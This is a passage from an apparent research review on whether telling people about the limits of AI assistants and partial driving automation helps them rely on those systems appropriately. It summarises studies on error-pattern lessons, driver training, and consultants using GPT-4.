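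The researchers simulated the AI to control its errors. Each participant judged 30 items. The AI made 1 error on 20 ordinary items and 7 on the other 10, which came from two groups chosen as its weak spots. The descriptions for those 10 items gave the AI's accuracy on that kind of item, for example 20%. The researchers told everyone with an AI that it was 90% accurate overall, although it got only 22 of the 30 items right.

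| Task | The AI's weak spots | Overall accuracy with AI and descriptions, compared with no AI | Accuracy on the weak spots, compared with AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | Reviews under 50 words; reviews with more than three exclamation marks | Higher | No significant difference |
| Satellite images | Clouds and glaciers; meadows and golf courses | No significant difference | No significant difference |
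| Birds | Two kinds of wren; two kinds of woodpecker | Higher | Higher for woodpeckers only |

The gains in overall accuracy don't isolate the effect of the descriptions, because they compare people who had both an AI and descriptions with people who had neither. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly in any task between people who had an AI with descriptions and those who had one without. Blanchard and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they report that the descriptions improved error verification and appropriate reliance across all three domains.

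The descriptions helped people catch more errors in only one of the six weak spots, the woodpeckers. Participants could tell the two species apart on their own, but the AI's wrong answers misled them unless they had read a description of the weak spot. People had little room to improve on the satellite images, because they were about 90% accurate without help and noticed the AI's errors even without a description.

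Cabrera and colleagues suspect that participants in the review task knew the AI was probably wrong but not whether to override it. Participants could have used the description without knowing anything about hotel reviews. A review is either genuine or fake, so if the AI is right 20% of the time, the opposite answer is right 80% of the time. The results suggest that few participants reasoned this way, so users may need to be told how to act on even an exact error rate.

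Participants who saw descriptions also relied more on the AI, on average, for the 20 ordinary items that no description covered. This happened in all three tasks, but it may not be a real effect, because Cabrera and colleagues report no significant difference on these items between the two groups that had an AI. They suggest that when errors fall into well-defined groups, the AI seems more dependable elsewhere. The extra reliance was appropriate here, since the AI was right on 19 of the 20 items. If a model had other weaknesses that nobody had described, the same reliance would lead people to accept more errors.

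### Lessons before the task

Users of a real assistant would usually have to learn its weaknesses in advance. In *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (2021), Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag asked participants to work out for themselves the patterns in a simulated AI's errors. The AI answered questions about Wikipedia passages on topics such as soccer, politics and music, and it was always right on some topics and always wrong on others.

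Fifty participants studied nine examples. After each one, they saw the correct answer, the AI's answer, two contrasting examples and the most informative words from similar passages, and wrote down a lesson. For each of 15 new questions, they then either answered it themselves or pressed a button to let the AI answer. While deciding, they could see their own lessons but not the AI's answer.

Teaching made almost no difference overall. Taught participants scored 58.2 out of 100 on a measure of how closely the words of an answer match the correct one. Another 50 people, who were not taught but could see the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it, scored 57.6. The taught group did better on questions they answered themselves (67.6 against 57.6) but worse on those they left to the AI (50.7 against 57.8), because they left it more questions that it got wrong. The untaught group had an advantage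 on the questions they left to the AI, since they could choose its answer when it matched their own.

Only 25 of the 50 taught participants wrote down the right lessons. They scored 62.8, compared with 53.5 for the other 25. Understanding the lessons may have caused the difference, but these participants may also have been more careful or better at the task. Even they scored only 53.4 on the questions they left to the AI. If they had followed their lessons consistently on the topics they had studied, they would have scored close to 100 there, because the AI was never wrong on its good topics. They had the correct rule in front of them, in their own words, so memory was not the problem. They seem either to have failed at the step Cranor calls knowledge transfer, or to have recognised that a rule applied and ignored it.

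In their 2023 experiments, Mozannar and colleagues used real AI models and wrote the lessons for the participants with the automated method. In one task, people looked for traffic lights in blurred pictures of roads. In the other, they answered multiple-choice questions from the MMLU test with help from GPT-3.5.

| Condition | Accuracy on traffic lights | Accuracy on MMLU questions |
|---|---|---|
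| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| Person alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| Person with AI, no lessons | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| Person with AI, after lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| Person with AI, after lessons, with recommendations on screen | 79.9% | 73.7% |
| Person with AI, recommendations on screen only | 81.4% | 69.8% |
| Person with AI, after practice and feedback without descriptions | 80.4% | Not tested |

The lessons raised accuracy on traffic lights by 5.4 percentage points, a statistically significant gain. People who took the lessons used the AI's answer more often (25.5% of the time, up from 16.5%) and decided faster. This is the clearest success in these experiments, because it involved a real model and people had to apply the lessons from memory.

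It is less clear that the descriptions were responsible. Practice with feedback alone gave 80.4%, which was not significantly better than no lessons. But the full lessons gave only 2.2 points more than practice alone, and with about 50 people in each group, that difference could be due to chance.

The lessons did not improve accuracy on the MMLU questions. Adding on-screen recommendations, so that people did not have to remember the lessons, did not help in either task. Accuracy fell by 5 points when MMLU participants saw only the recommendations, but the drop was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

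Mozannar and colleagues offer two reasons for the MMLU result. GPT-3.5 was so much better than the participants that they had little to gain by overruling it. It also gave a one-sentence explanation with each answer, and some explanations included a statement that the question lacked a clear answer, so participants without lessons already had some warning. Everyone in both experiments had also seen a card with general information about the AI, including its average accuracy, so the experiments measured how much the lessons added to that simpler disclosure.

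### Whether patterns exist and software can find them

Stringham and colleagues investigated the failure on MMLU, first checking whether there had been any patterns to teach. Using MMLU's subject labels, they found that GPT-3.5 had an error ratio above 0.5 in every mathematics subject and in two health subjects. The two health subjects accounted for 36.7% of its errors on health questions. The researchers repeated the analysis on MathCAMPS, a set of 4,900 school mathematics problems sorted by the skill each requires, and found five skills on which GPT-3.5 was error-prone. These accounted for 37.6% of its errors.

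Failure patterns therefore exist, at least in these tests. But GPT-4o, a stronger model, had only one error-prone skill in MathCAMPS, and it covered 11.2% of the model's errors, so a user who learned this pattern would have no specific warning for almost nine in ten errors. Grouping the problems differently might reveal more patterns, but the comparison suggests that disclosing a better model's error patterns may give users less to learn and prevent fewer of the errors that remain.

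The researchers then tested whether automatic methods could rediscover the patterns they had found. Another language model scored how well the methods' descriptions matched the known patterns, from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect match), and its scores agreed closely with a person's. A description scoring 4 is usually detailed enough to teach, while one scoring 3 often leaves out something important.

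The 2023 method scored between 2.4 and 3.25 on average, depending on the model and the test. A much simpler method, which gives GPT-4o the wrongly answered questions and asks what they have in common, mostly did better but varied widely, from about 2.2 to 4.5. For errors in abstract algebra, the simpler method's description mentioned field extensions and cyclic groups and scored 4. The 2023 method's description, "complex mathematical problem-solving and logical reasoning", could apply to most of mathematics and scored 3. The researchers supplied several of the methods with the number of patterns to find, which a maker investigating a new model would not know.

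### Anticipating errors without answering better

Poor descriptions might explain why the MMLU lessons failed, but Stringham and colleagues also suspected that joint accuracy was the wrong measure. A person may correctly judge that GPT-3.5 will get a question wrong but be unable to answer it herself, so joint accuracy would not show what she had learned. The researchers therefore asked people only whether they would use the AI for a question.

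Twenty participants, mostly doctoral students in language technology and their friends, judged 20 MMLU questions. They then took lessons based on descriptions that had failed to raise accuracy in 2023 and judged the same questions again. Eighteen of the 20 improved, and the average gain was large compared with the differences between people. Participants without graduate-level training in computer science gained 20 percentage points, compared with 11 for those who had it.

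This weakens the argument that poor descriptions caused the 2023 result, because the same descriptions now taught people something. But the study had no control group, so seeing the questions a second time may account for some of the improvement. The researchers also appear to have scored answers by their agreement with the lessons, not by whether GPT-3.5 got each question wrong. On questions that matched none of the lessons, scores rose from 0% to 63%, but before the lessons nobody could have known which questions those were. The study is therefore better evidence that people can apply lessons than that they can predict a model's errors.

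People also applied the lessons to topics they did not cover. Accuracy at anticipating failures rose from 60% to 92% for elementary mathematics, which the lessons covered, but fell from 64% to 12% for questions about moral scenarios. The lessons had said that the AI does well on sociology, and participants seem to have counted moral scenarios as sociology. They predicted failure on 16 of these questions before the lessons and on only 3 afterwards. Telling people what an assistant does well can therefore lead them to rely on it too much for related tasks.

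Stringham and colleagues did not measure joint accuracy, so the contrast is between two studies with different participants and procedures, but both results can easily be true. Suppose a user working alone gets a share *h* of the questions in a group right, and the AI's error ratio in that group is *r*. The AI is then right on 1/(1 + *r*) of them. Ignoring the AI raises accuracy only if *h* is greater than 1/(1 + *r*), or equivalently, if *r* is greater than (1 − *h*)/*h*.

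The MMLU participants in 2023 got 52.8% right on their own. If that share held within each group of questions, ignoring the AI would improve their accuracy only where its error ratio was above 0.89. At an error ratio of 0.5, the AI is still right on two thirds of the questions, so a participant who correctly learned that it is error-prone there and answered on her own would score about 14 points lower than if she had followed it. The 2023 method avoids such advice by comparing the AI with people before recommending anything, but this probably left few MMLU questions on which its lessons could help.

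The result changes if the user can look up the answer. If she finds the right one 95% of the time, *h* is 0.95, and doubting the AI improves accuracy wherever its error ratio is above about 0.05, though each search takes time. Lessons about failure patterns are therefore most useful to people who can verify an answer, like the Alabama lawyer with his legal database. None of these studies tested this. In the pilot for the 2025 study, some participants assumed they could use other resources, and the researchers treated this as a misunderstanding of the instructions.

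### From experiments to everyday use

These experiments concentrated the AI's errors in ways that made the patterns easier to teach. In the study by Cabrera and colleagues, the two described groups covered 7 of the AI's 8 errors, or 88%, compared with the 11.2% that Stringham's team found for GPT-4o. The AI in the 2021 experiment was entirely right or entirely wrong on each topic. Even in the GPT-3.5 test, Mozannar and colleagues deliberately included five subjects where the model did unusually well and five where it did unusually badly.

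The researchers could find the patterns only because they had a fixed set of questions with known answers. The maker of an assistant can do the same with exam questions, but the share of errors a pattern covers depends on what people ask. A law firm asks a different mix of questions from those in MMLU, so a pattern that covers a third of the errors on that test may cover almost none of the errors on the firm's questions. It is also unclear whether a general-purpose assistant's errors on real work are regular enough to describe.

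In short sessions, participants judged between 15 and 30 items, usually straight after the lessons, so nobody had weeks to forget the lessons or get used to ignoring them. The model also stayed the same. Cabrera and colleagues suggest issuing new descriptions with each model update, but users would then also have to unlearn the old ones.

Finally, the participants' only job was to judge the AI's output. For each item, they had to decide whether to use the AI's answer, which reminded them that it might be wrong. People who use an assistant for their own work get no such reminder, and they have to divide their attention between the work and the assistant's answers.

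## Drivers told what their car's automation cannot do

Partial driving automation usually combines two functions. *Adaptive cruise control* keeps the car at a chosen speed and brakes when the vehicle ahead slows down, so that a gap remains between them. *Lane keeping assistance* steers the car within its lane. The driver must watch the road throughout and take over in any situation the automation can't handle.

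Participants in the experiments on error patterns only had to judge a model's answers, whereas drivers also have a journey to attend to. Owner's manuals typically list the situations in which a car's automation may not work. Researchers have given drivers such statements and then recorded whether they took over in time. These studies can show what people do after they have read and understood a disclosure.

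In a 2016 survey cited in *Training to Support Appropriate Reliance on Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (DeGuzman, 2023), only 17% of drivers correctly answered a question about what adaptive cruise control does. *Do I have it?* (Mohammad, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that many drivers still misjudge their own vehicle's automation.

### Limits that drivers never meet

In 2013 Beggiato and Krems published an experiment that tracked how a description of adaptive cruise control affects people's trust in the system and their mental models of it over time. They divided 51 participants into three groups. One group read a realistic description that covered every potential failure, another read an idealised description that mentioned none, and the third read an incorrect one.

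DeGuzman reports that, at first, participants who had read about more limits trusted the system less than those who had read about fewer. But experience gradually came to matter more than the descriptions. *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes*, a dissertation on how drivers come to understand such systems, reports that even incorrect and incomplete mental models became more realistic with use. An idealised description raised trust only briefly, and trust then fell steadily as drivers ran into problems they hadn't been told about. Makers who want lasting trust therefore have a reason to be open about a system's limits.

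Experience can correct a driver's belief about a system only if something tests it, and drivers tend to forget stated limits they never encounter. *Learning and development of trust, acceptance and the mental model of ACC* (Beggiato, Pereira and colleagues, 2015) followed 15 drivers who were new to adaptive cruise control through ten drives on real roads. Their trust and their sense of having learned the system levelled off after about five drives, while their memory of limits they had not experienced faded. The sample was small, and drivers who could not recall a limit when asked might still recognise it on the road.

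Drivers rarely encounter most limits. In one of DeGuzman's studies, 25 participants had used these functions during the four to nine weeks between two sessions, and 12 of them had watched a training video that listed 41 limits. Only three of the 25 reported that a function had reached one of its limits in that time, so most had driven for weeks without a reminder of what they had learned.

Knowing the limits may also affect trust less among people who use the system. DeGuzman surveyed drivers in the United States and Canada about adaptive cruise control. Among 260 who had never used it, those who could better tell its real capabilities from its limits trusted it less. Among 94 owners, the relationship was in the same direction but a little more than half as strong. It was not statistically significant, so the survey does not settle whether this knowledge makes a difference to owners.

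### Matching a limit to the road ahead

A driver who remembers what she learned must still recognise when it applies. Boelhouwer, van den Beukel and colleagues tested whether understanding the system helps with this in *Should I take over?* (2019). They took drivers who had never used the automation and explained to some of them, but not others, how the car's sensors work and how far they reach. According to DeGuzman's summary, the explanation did not significantly improve drivers' decisions about when to take over, probably because they found it hard to remember and apply while the traffic was changing quickly.

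Two events from DeGuzman's simulator study show how hard this can be. In both, a vehicle moves into the driver's lane, but the cruise control can brake only so hard, and it has enough room to slow the car in only one of them. Even a driver who knows about this limit would still have to judge the distance and closing speed to tell the two events apart.

Drivers handle a limit better when they can connect it to something visible. *Reaction to a critical situation during driving with Adaptive Cruise Control* (2015) describes a study with 26 participants. DeGuzman reports that drivers who were aware of a specific limit, such as the system's failure to react to stationary vehicles, took over sooner when they encountered it. Drivers who know about a limit may also be more careful in general, which would make knowing about it seem more helpful than it is.

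In an earlier study, DeGuzman (2019) trained 16 drivers to identify failures that they could predict from the situation, as opposed to mechanical faults or software errors. The drivers changed where they looked as a predictable failure approached, and they put their hands on the wheel and took over sooner than they did for other failures. Since all 16 had received the training, it may not explain the difference. Untrained drivers might also have reacted sooner to a failure with a visible cause.

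Carney, Gaspar and Horrey provided better evidence for training in a 2022 study that DeGuzman summarises. They compared three groups of drivers. One had owned a car with adaptive cruise control for six months. The other two had never used it, and only one of them received training, which was based on an owner's manual. When the drivers had to take control of the speed in a simulator, the trained group did so fastest, followed by the owners and then the untrained group. A conventional list of limits can therefore help people react. It is unclear whether the trained drivers would have kept their advantage after six months of uneventful driving.

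### Seeing the obstacle and waiting for the car

Victor and colleagues (2018) tested whether drivers who had been told the limits of their car's automation would act when they met one on a test track near Gothenburg. Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues later analysed the drivers' reactions second by second in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (2021).

Of the 76 participants, 16 received written instructions and 60 received more detailed classroom training. The researchers told them to supervise the car continuously and to intervene whenever necessary. The researchers also stressed the limits of the automation and gave examples of things it would not handle, including objects in the lane. Each participant then spent 30 minutes in a Volvo that followed another car at up to 70 km/h. A safety driver in the back seat simulated the automation, which performed very reliably. Participants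 who looked away for too long got a dashboard message to watch the road.

After half an hour, the car in front suddenly left the lane and revealed a stationary obstacle, either an inflatable car or a garbage bag. Participants could glimpse it earlier from the top of a rise, about 11 seconds before reaching it. When it reappeared, they had about three seconds and 60 metres left. Their own car neither braked nor warned them.

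Twenty-one of the 76 drivers (28%) hit the obstacle. All but one of the 76 kept their eyes on the road ahead throughout the last two seconds, so at least 20 of the 21 were looking towards the obstacle as they drove into it. None of the 21 braked. About half never steered, and about a third never put a hand on the wheel. Afterwards, 95% of them said they had expected the automation to act, although the researchers had told them it would not.

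Pipkorn and colleagues compared 46 drivers who reported high trust in the automation's ability to handle the obstacle with 26 who reported low trust. Both groups first showed surprise about seven and a half seconds before reaching it. The typical low-trust driver started steering 1.9 seconds before reaching the obstacle, and the typical high-trust driver 1.1 seconds before. At 70 km/h, a car travels about 16 metres in that extra 0.8 seconds. Only high-trust drivers crashed. The researchers suggest that these drivers let the obstacle get closer before acting because they were waiting for the car to respond.

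Participants rated their trust only after the event, which weakens this explanation. Someone who has just driven into a garbage bag may decide that she must have trusted the car, so Pipkorn and colleagues treat the result as an association. The delay itself also appeared in *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, a simulator study in which drivers responded to hazards later when the car was driving than when they drove it themselves.

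Requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel did not help. Of the 30 participants who had to do so, 9 crashed, compared with 12 of the 46 who were free to take their hands off. Attention earlier in the drive did play a part, as about 70% of those who crashed had spent relatively little of the previous half hour looking at the road ahead. Researchers have also studied this lapse in the laboratory, with operators who monitor automation while doing other work.

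Everyone in these experiments received instructions, so there is no way to tell how many crashes the instructions prevented. Some of the 55 drivers who avoided the obstacle may have done so because of them. The others are unlikely to have hit it because they forgot the instructions or lacked visible evidence, since they had been told within the past hour or so that they were responsible for objects in the lane and were looking at the obstacle.

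### Forty-one limits or two examples

Longer lists of limits seem unlikely to solve these problems. DeGuzman and Donmez (2022), in *Drivers don't need to learn all ADAS limitations*, tested an alternative that emphasises the driver's responsibility. (ADAS, or advanced driver assistance systems, is the industry's term for functions like these.) Their 62 participants each watched one of two videos, both about eight minutes long. Half had used both functions at least five times, and the rest had never used either.

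Both videos began by explaining what the functions do and what their sensors detect. The first then went through 20 situations in which adaptive cruise control might not work and 21 in which lane keeping might not. The second showed only two situations, a slower car cutting in and a road with missing lane markings. It showed each twice, first with the driver looking at a phone and crashing, then with the driver paying attention and intervening.

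Before and after the video, and again four to nine weeks later, participants watched 16 dashcam clips, eight of which would require the driver to take over, and said what they would do if both functions were on. Participants who had seen 41 limits were no better at telling which clips required a takeover than those who had seen two examples. Among people new to the automation, both groups improved and were still better weeks later. Among experienced users, neither video made a significant difference. Every participant saw a video, so some of the improvement may have come from watching the same clips again, although the researchers never told participants which answers were right.

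The long list's one distinct effect was that, immediately after watching it, people were more inclined to say they would take over, both in clips that called for it and in clips that didn't. Although the list was very specific, it added the kind of general doubt one would expect from a general warning. By the second session, the two groups no longer differed significantly.

Some people took the list as a reason to avoid the automation. Of the participants who were new to it, 44% were less interested in using it after seeing the list, compared with 13% in each of the other groups, though this difference was not statistically significant. One complained of "too many negative possibilities". But two others said that knowing where the functions might fail would make them more comfortable doing something else in situations that were not on the list, and one of them compared such a situation to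 a green light.

DeGuzman then compared the two kinds of training in a simulator. Thirteen drivers received training on the limits, 13 on their responsibility, and 14 received none. All 40 had a second task on a screen, which gave them a reason to look away from the road, and an attention monitor that alerted them when they looked away for too long. Each driver met eight events. In four, the driver had to act to avoid a collision, and in the other four the car could slow down in time by itself.

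When nothing on the road hinted at an approaching event, drivers with the responsibility training looked at the second task for three seconds or more 75% less often than untrained drivers and 65% less often than drivers trained on the limits. The published version, *Training benefits driver behaviour while using automation with an attention monitoring system* (2024), reports no such benefit from the training on limits. That training may even have done harm. According to an abstract of the same study, drivers who received it took over later than the responsibility group and, as DeGuzman reports, later than untrained drivers.

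That last result conflicts with the finding from Carney's team, whose drivers reacted faster after training based on a manual. In DeGuzman's simulator, the attention monitor was already directing drivers' eyes back to the road, which could explain why a list helped little, but not why it would slow them down. Each group had only 13 or 14 people, so the result should be replicated before anyone concludes that it is better to tell drivers nothing.

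These studies also don't prove that the message about responsibility produced the benefits. Besides giving that message, the second video named two limits, acted out the consequences of ignoring them, and gave viewers much less to remember. In the simulator, the responsibility training had added benefits at events it had covered, which suggests that the examples themselves taught people something. Five participants in the online study said it had helped to see what happens when a driver isn't paying attention.

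Training can also lead drivers to overestimate a system, even when it states the limits, if it describes the system too optimistically. In a 2020 study that DeGuzman describes, Singer and Jenness included the limits in everyone's training, but they told some drivers about a system called "AutonoDrive" in optimistic terms and others about "DriveAssist" in more realistic terms. Drivers in the AutonoDrive group were more likely to believe that the system could handle situations beyond its abilities, and they spent more time with their hands off the wheel.

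### How far this applies to assistants

Users of AI assistants probably also forget limits they haven't run into, and the problem may be worse for them than for drivers. A lawyer whose assistant has supplied real citations for months is in much the same position as a driver whose car has always braked in time. But a driver usually notices when the car fails, because it drifts out of its lane or comes too close to the vehicle ahead. If nobody looks up an invented citation, the lawyer will assume it is real, so she could run into the limit several times and still forget it. Experience corrected drivers' mistaken mental models, but for the same reason it may not correct those of assistant users.

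Recognising when a limit applies should often be easier with an assistant than with a car's automation. A driver must spot the relevant feature of a changing scene, whereas a lawyer who knows that assistants invent citations can easily tell when she is asking for citations. This advantage disappears if the limit depends on something she can't see in her question, such as how obscure a ruling is. She would then have to estimate that before she could apply what she had learned, just as a driver must judge whether the cruise control has room to brake.

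The test-track crashes are a less direct parallel. Those drivers could see the hazard and had about three seconds to decide whether the car would deal with it. Someone reading an assistant's answer is rarely under that kind of time pressure, so a hesitation of 0.8 seconds would not matter. She can reread the answer, look up a source or ask a colleague. However, the text may show no sign of an error, and there will be no collision to alert her if she fails to catch it in time. She may also assume that the assistant would have mentioned any problem, much as the drivers expected the car to act.

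Training on responsibility also probably would not work as well for assistants. A driver can follow the instruction to watch the road at all times. She has to give up looking at her phone, but the car still steers and brakes, and a monitor can alert her if her attention wanders. The equivalent instruction for an assistant's user would be to verify every answer, which could take as long as doing the work without help. If she has time to check only some answers, accepting responsibility does not help her choose which.

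## Consultants using GPT-4 on a task it handled badly

A consultant who asks an assistant to analyse a company has much longer than a driver to judge the result, and can check it against the same documents. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 758 employees of Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a large management consulting firm, worked on realistic assignments with or without GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model. A first version of the paper came out in September 2023 and the peer-reviewed article in March 2026, but the experiment used the GPT-4 that OpenAI offered at the end of April 2023, so the results describe an old model.

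The participants were volunteers early in their careers, about 7% of the firm's consultants at that level. They had good reason to try hard, because serious participation counted towards their annual bonus, the bottom 5% lost that credit, and managers learned who was in the top 20%.

### A case that GPT-4 would get wrong

Half of the consultants, 373 people, worked on a business case about Kleding, a fictitious company with three brands. They received a spreadsheet of financial data and notes from interviews with company insiders, and had to tell the chief executive which brand to invest in to increase revenue, a question with only one right answer. The spreadsheet looked complete, but details in the interviews changed how to read it and pointed to a different brand than the spreadsheet alone suggested.

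BCG staff and the researchers adapted the case from cases the firm uses in job interviews. They revised it over several rounds of testing until GPT-4, given the instructions and files, chose the wrong brand on its first attempt. A consultant could still succeed by reading the notes closely or by pressing GPT-4 to work through the problem.

Everyone first solved a similar case without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to work on the Kleding case without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 after an overview of how to use it.

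| Group | Consultants | Chose the right brand | Average time | Coherence of the recommendation (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 129 | 84.5% | 38 minutes | 5.9 |
| GPT-4 | 119 | 70.6% | 31 minutes | 6.9 |
| GPT-4 with overview | 125 | 60.0% | 26 minutes | 7.3 |

Both groups with GPT-4 did worse than the group without it, and the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. Together they were right 65% of the time, 19 percentage points below the consultants who worked without GPT-4. (The article's abstract gives this as "19% less likely", but the relative drop is about 23%.) Using GPT-4 was optional, but almost everyone who had access to it used it.

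These consultants could verify the answer, because they had all the documents and most of their colleagues solved the case from those documents alone. They were better placed to check than the laypeople who asked assistants about headaches and blood thinners.

A manager reading the recommendations would have had trouble spotting the bad ones. Graders who did not know the right brand scored each recommendation for clarity, persuasiveness and coherence. Even among consultants who chose the wrong brand, those with GPT-4 scored about one and a half points higher than those without it. That comparison rests on only about 20 wrong answers in the control group, but overall GPT-4 clearly made the recommendations better argued while leading more consultants to choose the wrong brand.

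### What the overview taught

The group with the overview was right 10.6 percentage points less often than the group that had GPT-4 alone. The difference is not statistically significant at the 5% level. The p-value is between 0.08 and 0.10, depending on which characteristics the analysis controls for, so a gap this large would occur by chance about one time in ten or twelve if the overview had no effect. A 95% confidence interval estimated from the group sizes runs from about 1 point better to 22 points worse. The overview may have done considerable harm or none, but a large benefit is unlikely.

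Dell'Acqua and colleagues describe the overview as instruction in *prompt engineering*, or wording requests so that a model gives better output. Blanchard and colleagues also list it only as prompt engineering training. The overview's videos and documents showed effective ways to use the tool. If it had covered nothing else, the experiment would provide little evidence about disclosure, because people can learn to write good prompts without learning where a model fails.

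*How People Can Create—and Destroy—Value with Generative AI* (Candelon, Krayer and colleagues, 2023), which shares three authors with the journal article, describes the training more fully. The session lasted about 30 minutes. Consultants heard about good practice, saw it applied to a sample task, and then tried GPT-4 on the case they had just solved without it. Trainers also told those about to work on the Kleding case about the pitfalls of using GPT-4 for business problems, showed them an example of it failing at reasoning, and cautioned them against relying on it heavily for such tasks.

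The overview therefore included a statement of limits that was good by the standards of most disclosures. It was correct, it clearly applied to the task, and the consultants received it shortly before they needed it. Even so, 50 of the 125 consultants recommended the wrong brand, compared with about 19 expected at the control group's error rate.

People can therefore receive half an hour of training that includes a correct caution and still do much worse than they would have without the tool. This doesn't show that the caution was useless or harmful, because no group learned to write prompts without also hearing it. The prompting lesson may have increased reliance on the tool while the caution reduced it a little. Separating the two effects would have required one group taught only about prompting and another taught only about limits.

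Candelon and colleagues wonder whether training made the consultants overconfident in their ability to use GPT-4. The timings offer some support. Consultants who had the overview finished almost five minutes sooner than those who had GPT-4 alone, a statistically significant difference. They may have checked GPT-4's output less, but practice with a tool can also make people faster without making them less careful.

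The practice could have undermined the caution if GPT-4 did well on the earlier case, because consultants would have seen it succeed at the kind of problem they had just heard it was bad at. The caution not to rely heavily on GPT-4 also left consultants to decide how much was too much, and whether to doubt its arithmetic, its reading of the interviews or its choice of brand.

Candelon and colleagues overstate it when they write that participants who had been warned "did not challenge" GPT-4's output. Of the 125 consultants given the overview, 75 chose the right brand, although the case was designed so that GPT-4's first answer would be wrong. Many of them must have rejected that answer or prompted GPT-4 for a different one.

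The published results don't show what the other 50 were thinking. In informal conversations, many participants told the researchers that they had found GPT-4's reasons very convincing. GPT-4 gave those reasons after making its recommendation, so they justified the choice rather than recording how it was made. A consultant could have remembered the caution, doubted the recommendation, asked for the reasoning, and been reassured. Others may never have doubted it.

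Even the consultants who had done best on the first case performed 17% worse with GPT-4 than without it. The training lasted only half an hour, much less than physicians received in a later trial.

### An uneven frontier

The other 385 consultants worked through 18 tasks to develop a new shoe for a neglected market, from generating ideas to writing a press release. GPT-4 helped a great deal with this work. On average, graders gave 4.4 out of 10 to consultants without AI, 5.7 to those with GPT-4, and 5.9 to those who also had the overview. The small gain from the overview was statistically significant in the main analyses.

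Consultants working on the shoe tended to do best when they left GPT-4's text alone. According to Candelon and colleagues, each 10% departure from GPT-4's draft was associated with a drop of around 17 percentile points in a submission's quality ranking. This is a correlation, and weaker consultants may have rewritten more. But it suggests that accepting what GPT-4 wrote helped on the shoe assignment, though it was a mistake on the Kleding one. Teaching these consultants to be more doubtful of everything GPT-4 wrote might have improved their work for Kleding but made their work on the shoe worse.

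Dell'Acqua and colleagues use the term *jagged technological frontier* for the boundary between tasks that people do better with AI and tasks that they do worse with it. The frontier is jagged because tasks that seem equally hard to a professional can fall on opposite sides. Its position depends on the person's ability as well as the model's, as with lessons on failure patterns.

This makes a statement of limits difficult to write. "Do not use GPT-4 for business cases" would have been too broad, because GPT-4 improved the written argument in the Kleding case even though it handled another part of the assignment badly. "GPT-4 may miss details in interviews that change the meaning of the figures" would have been much more useful, but someone would first have had to discover this weakness. The designers, who included senior consultants, needed several rounds of trial and error to create tasks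 that GPT-4 would handle well and tasks it would handle badly. A junior consultant with a deadline is unlikely to tell which is which just by looking at a task.

The experiment can't show how much of a consultant's work lay outside the frontier. It included only one such case, a limitation Dell'Acqua and colleagues acknowledge, and they chose that case because GPT-4 failed at it. A case that GPT-4 got wrong only half the time would have done less damage, but it might also have been harder to warn people about. The researchers also didn't include the concept of the frontier in the plan they registered before the experiment. The frontier is best understood as an interpretation of the results, and the experiment did not test it separately.

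### Guessing from one answer to the next

Users who lack a reliable statement of a model's limits judge what else it can do from the answers they have seen. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call this the *human generalization function*. They write it as *b*(*x* | *x*′, *f*), the probability a person assigns to model *f* answering question *x* correctly after seeing how it answered another question, *x*′.

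To measure it, they asked people online to estimate how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. Each person then saw the model's response to a different question and could revise the estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in two collections, one of which was MMLU. The researchers did not name the model.

In a pilot survey, people usually kept their estimate when the two questions were drawn at random. The researchers so trained a small language model, BERT, to predict which pairs would change people's minds, and used mostly those pairs in the next stage of the survey. They collected 18,972 examples over seven such stages and a final test.

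People generalized in fairly regular ways. In the final test, BERT's predictions scored 0.81 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while predictions based only on whether the first answer was right scored 0.60. For random pairs of questions, BERT's predictions also suggest that a wrong answer changes people's expectations more often than a right one (46% versus 32% of the time).

These regular habits often misled people about actual models. Vafa and colleagues show two almost identical puzzles about players swapping positions in a football match. People who saw a model solve one became more confident that it would solve the other, but Meta's Llama 2 got the first right and the second wrong. It also worked out an economic quantity correctly but failed at basic arithmetic, which would be strange in a person. People can usually assume that a colleague who can do a harder task can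 also do an easier one, and they seem to assume the same of models.

One possible reason the warning at BCG didn't work well is that its example of GPT-4 failing at reasoning looked too different from the Kleding case to change what consultants expected of GPT-4 on that case.

### How a more capable model can do worse

A model's usefulness depends on which questions people give it as well as on how many it can answer. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary models. To put numbers on their example, suppose there are 100 questions each in arithmetic, single-variable calculus and multivariable calculus. Model A can do only the arithmetic. Model B can do the arithmetic and multivariable calculus but, oddly, not the single-variable calculus, so it is at least as good as A on every question.

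A user tries both. She correctly concludes that A can do only arithmetic, gives it those 100 questions, and gets 100 right answers. She sees B solve a multivariable problem, concludes that it can do all the mathematics, and gives it all 300 questions, of which it gets 200 right and 100 wrong. If a wrong answer does half as much harm as a right one does good, B is still better, with a net value of 150 compared with 100. If a wrong answer does twice as much harm as a right one does good, B's net value is zero.

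The researchers then estimated how eight real models would fare. Let *y* be 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it does not, let *b* be the person's belief that it will, and let α be the cost of a wrong answer relative to the value of a right one. The score for one question is

*yb* + α(1 − *y*)(1 − *b*).

This rewards confidence in right answers and doubt about wrong ones, and doubt counts for more as errors become more serious. A sensible user relies on the model only if the expected gain, *b*, is larger than the expected loss, α(1 − *b*), or equivalently, if *b* is above α/(1 + α). That threshold is 50% when α is 1 and 99% when α is 99.

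| Model | 50% threshold | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.386 | 0.382 |
| Llama 2 (70 billion parameters) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| Alpaca (7 billion parameters) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |

GPT-4 scored best of the eight models at the 50% threshold and worst at 99%, where Alpaca, a much smaller model, scored best. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence when errors have serious consequences.

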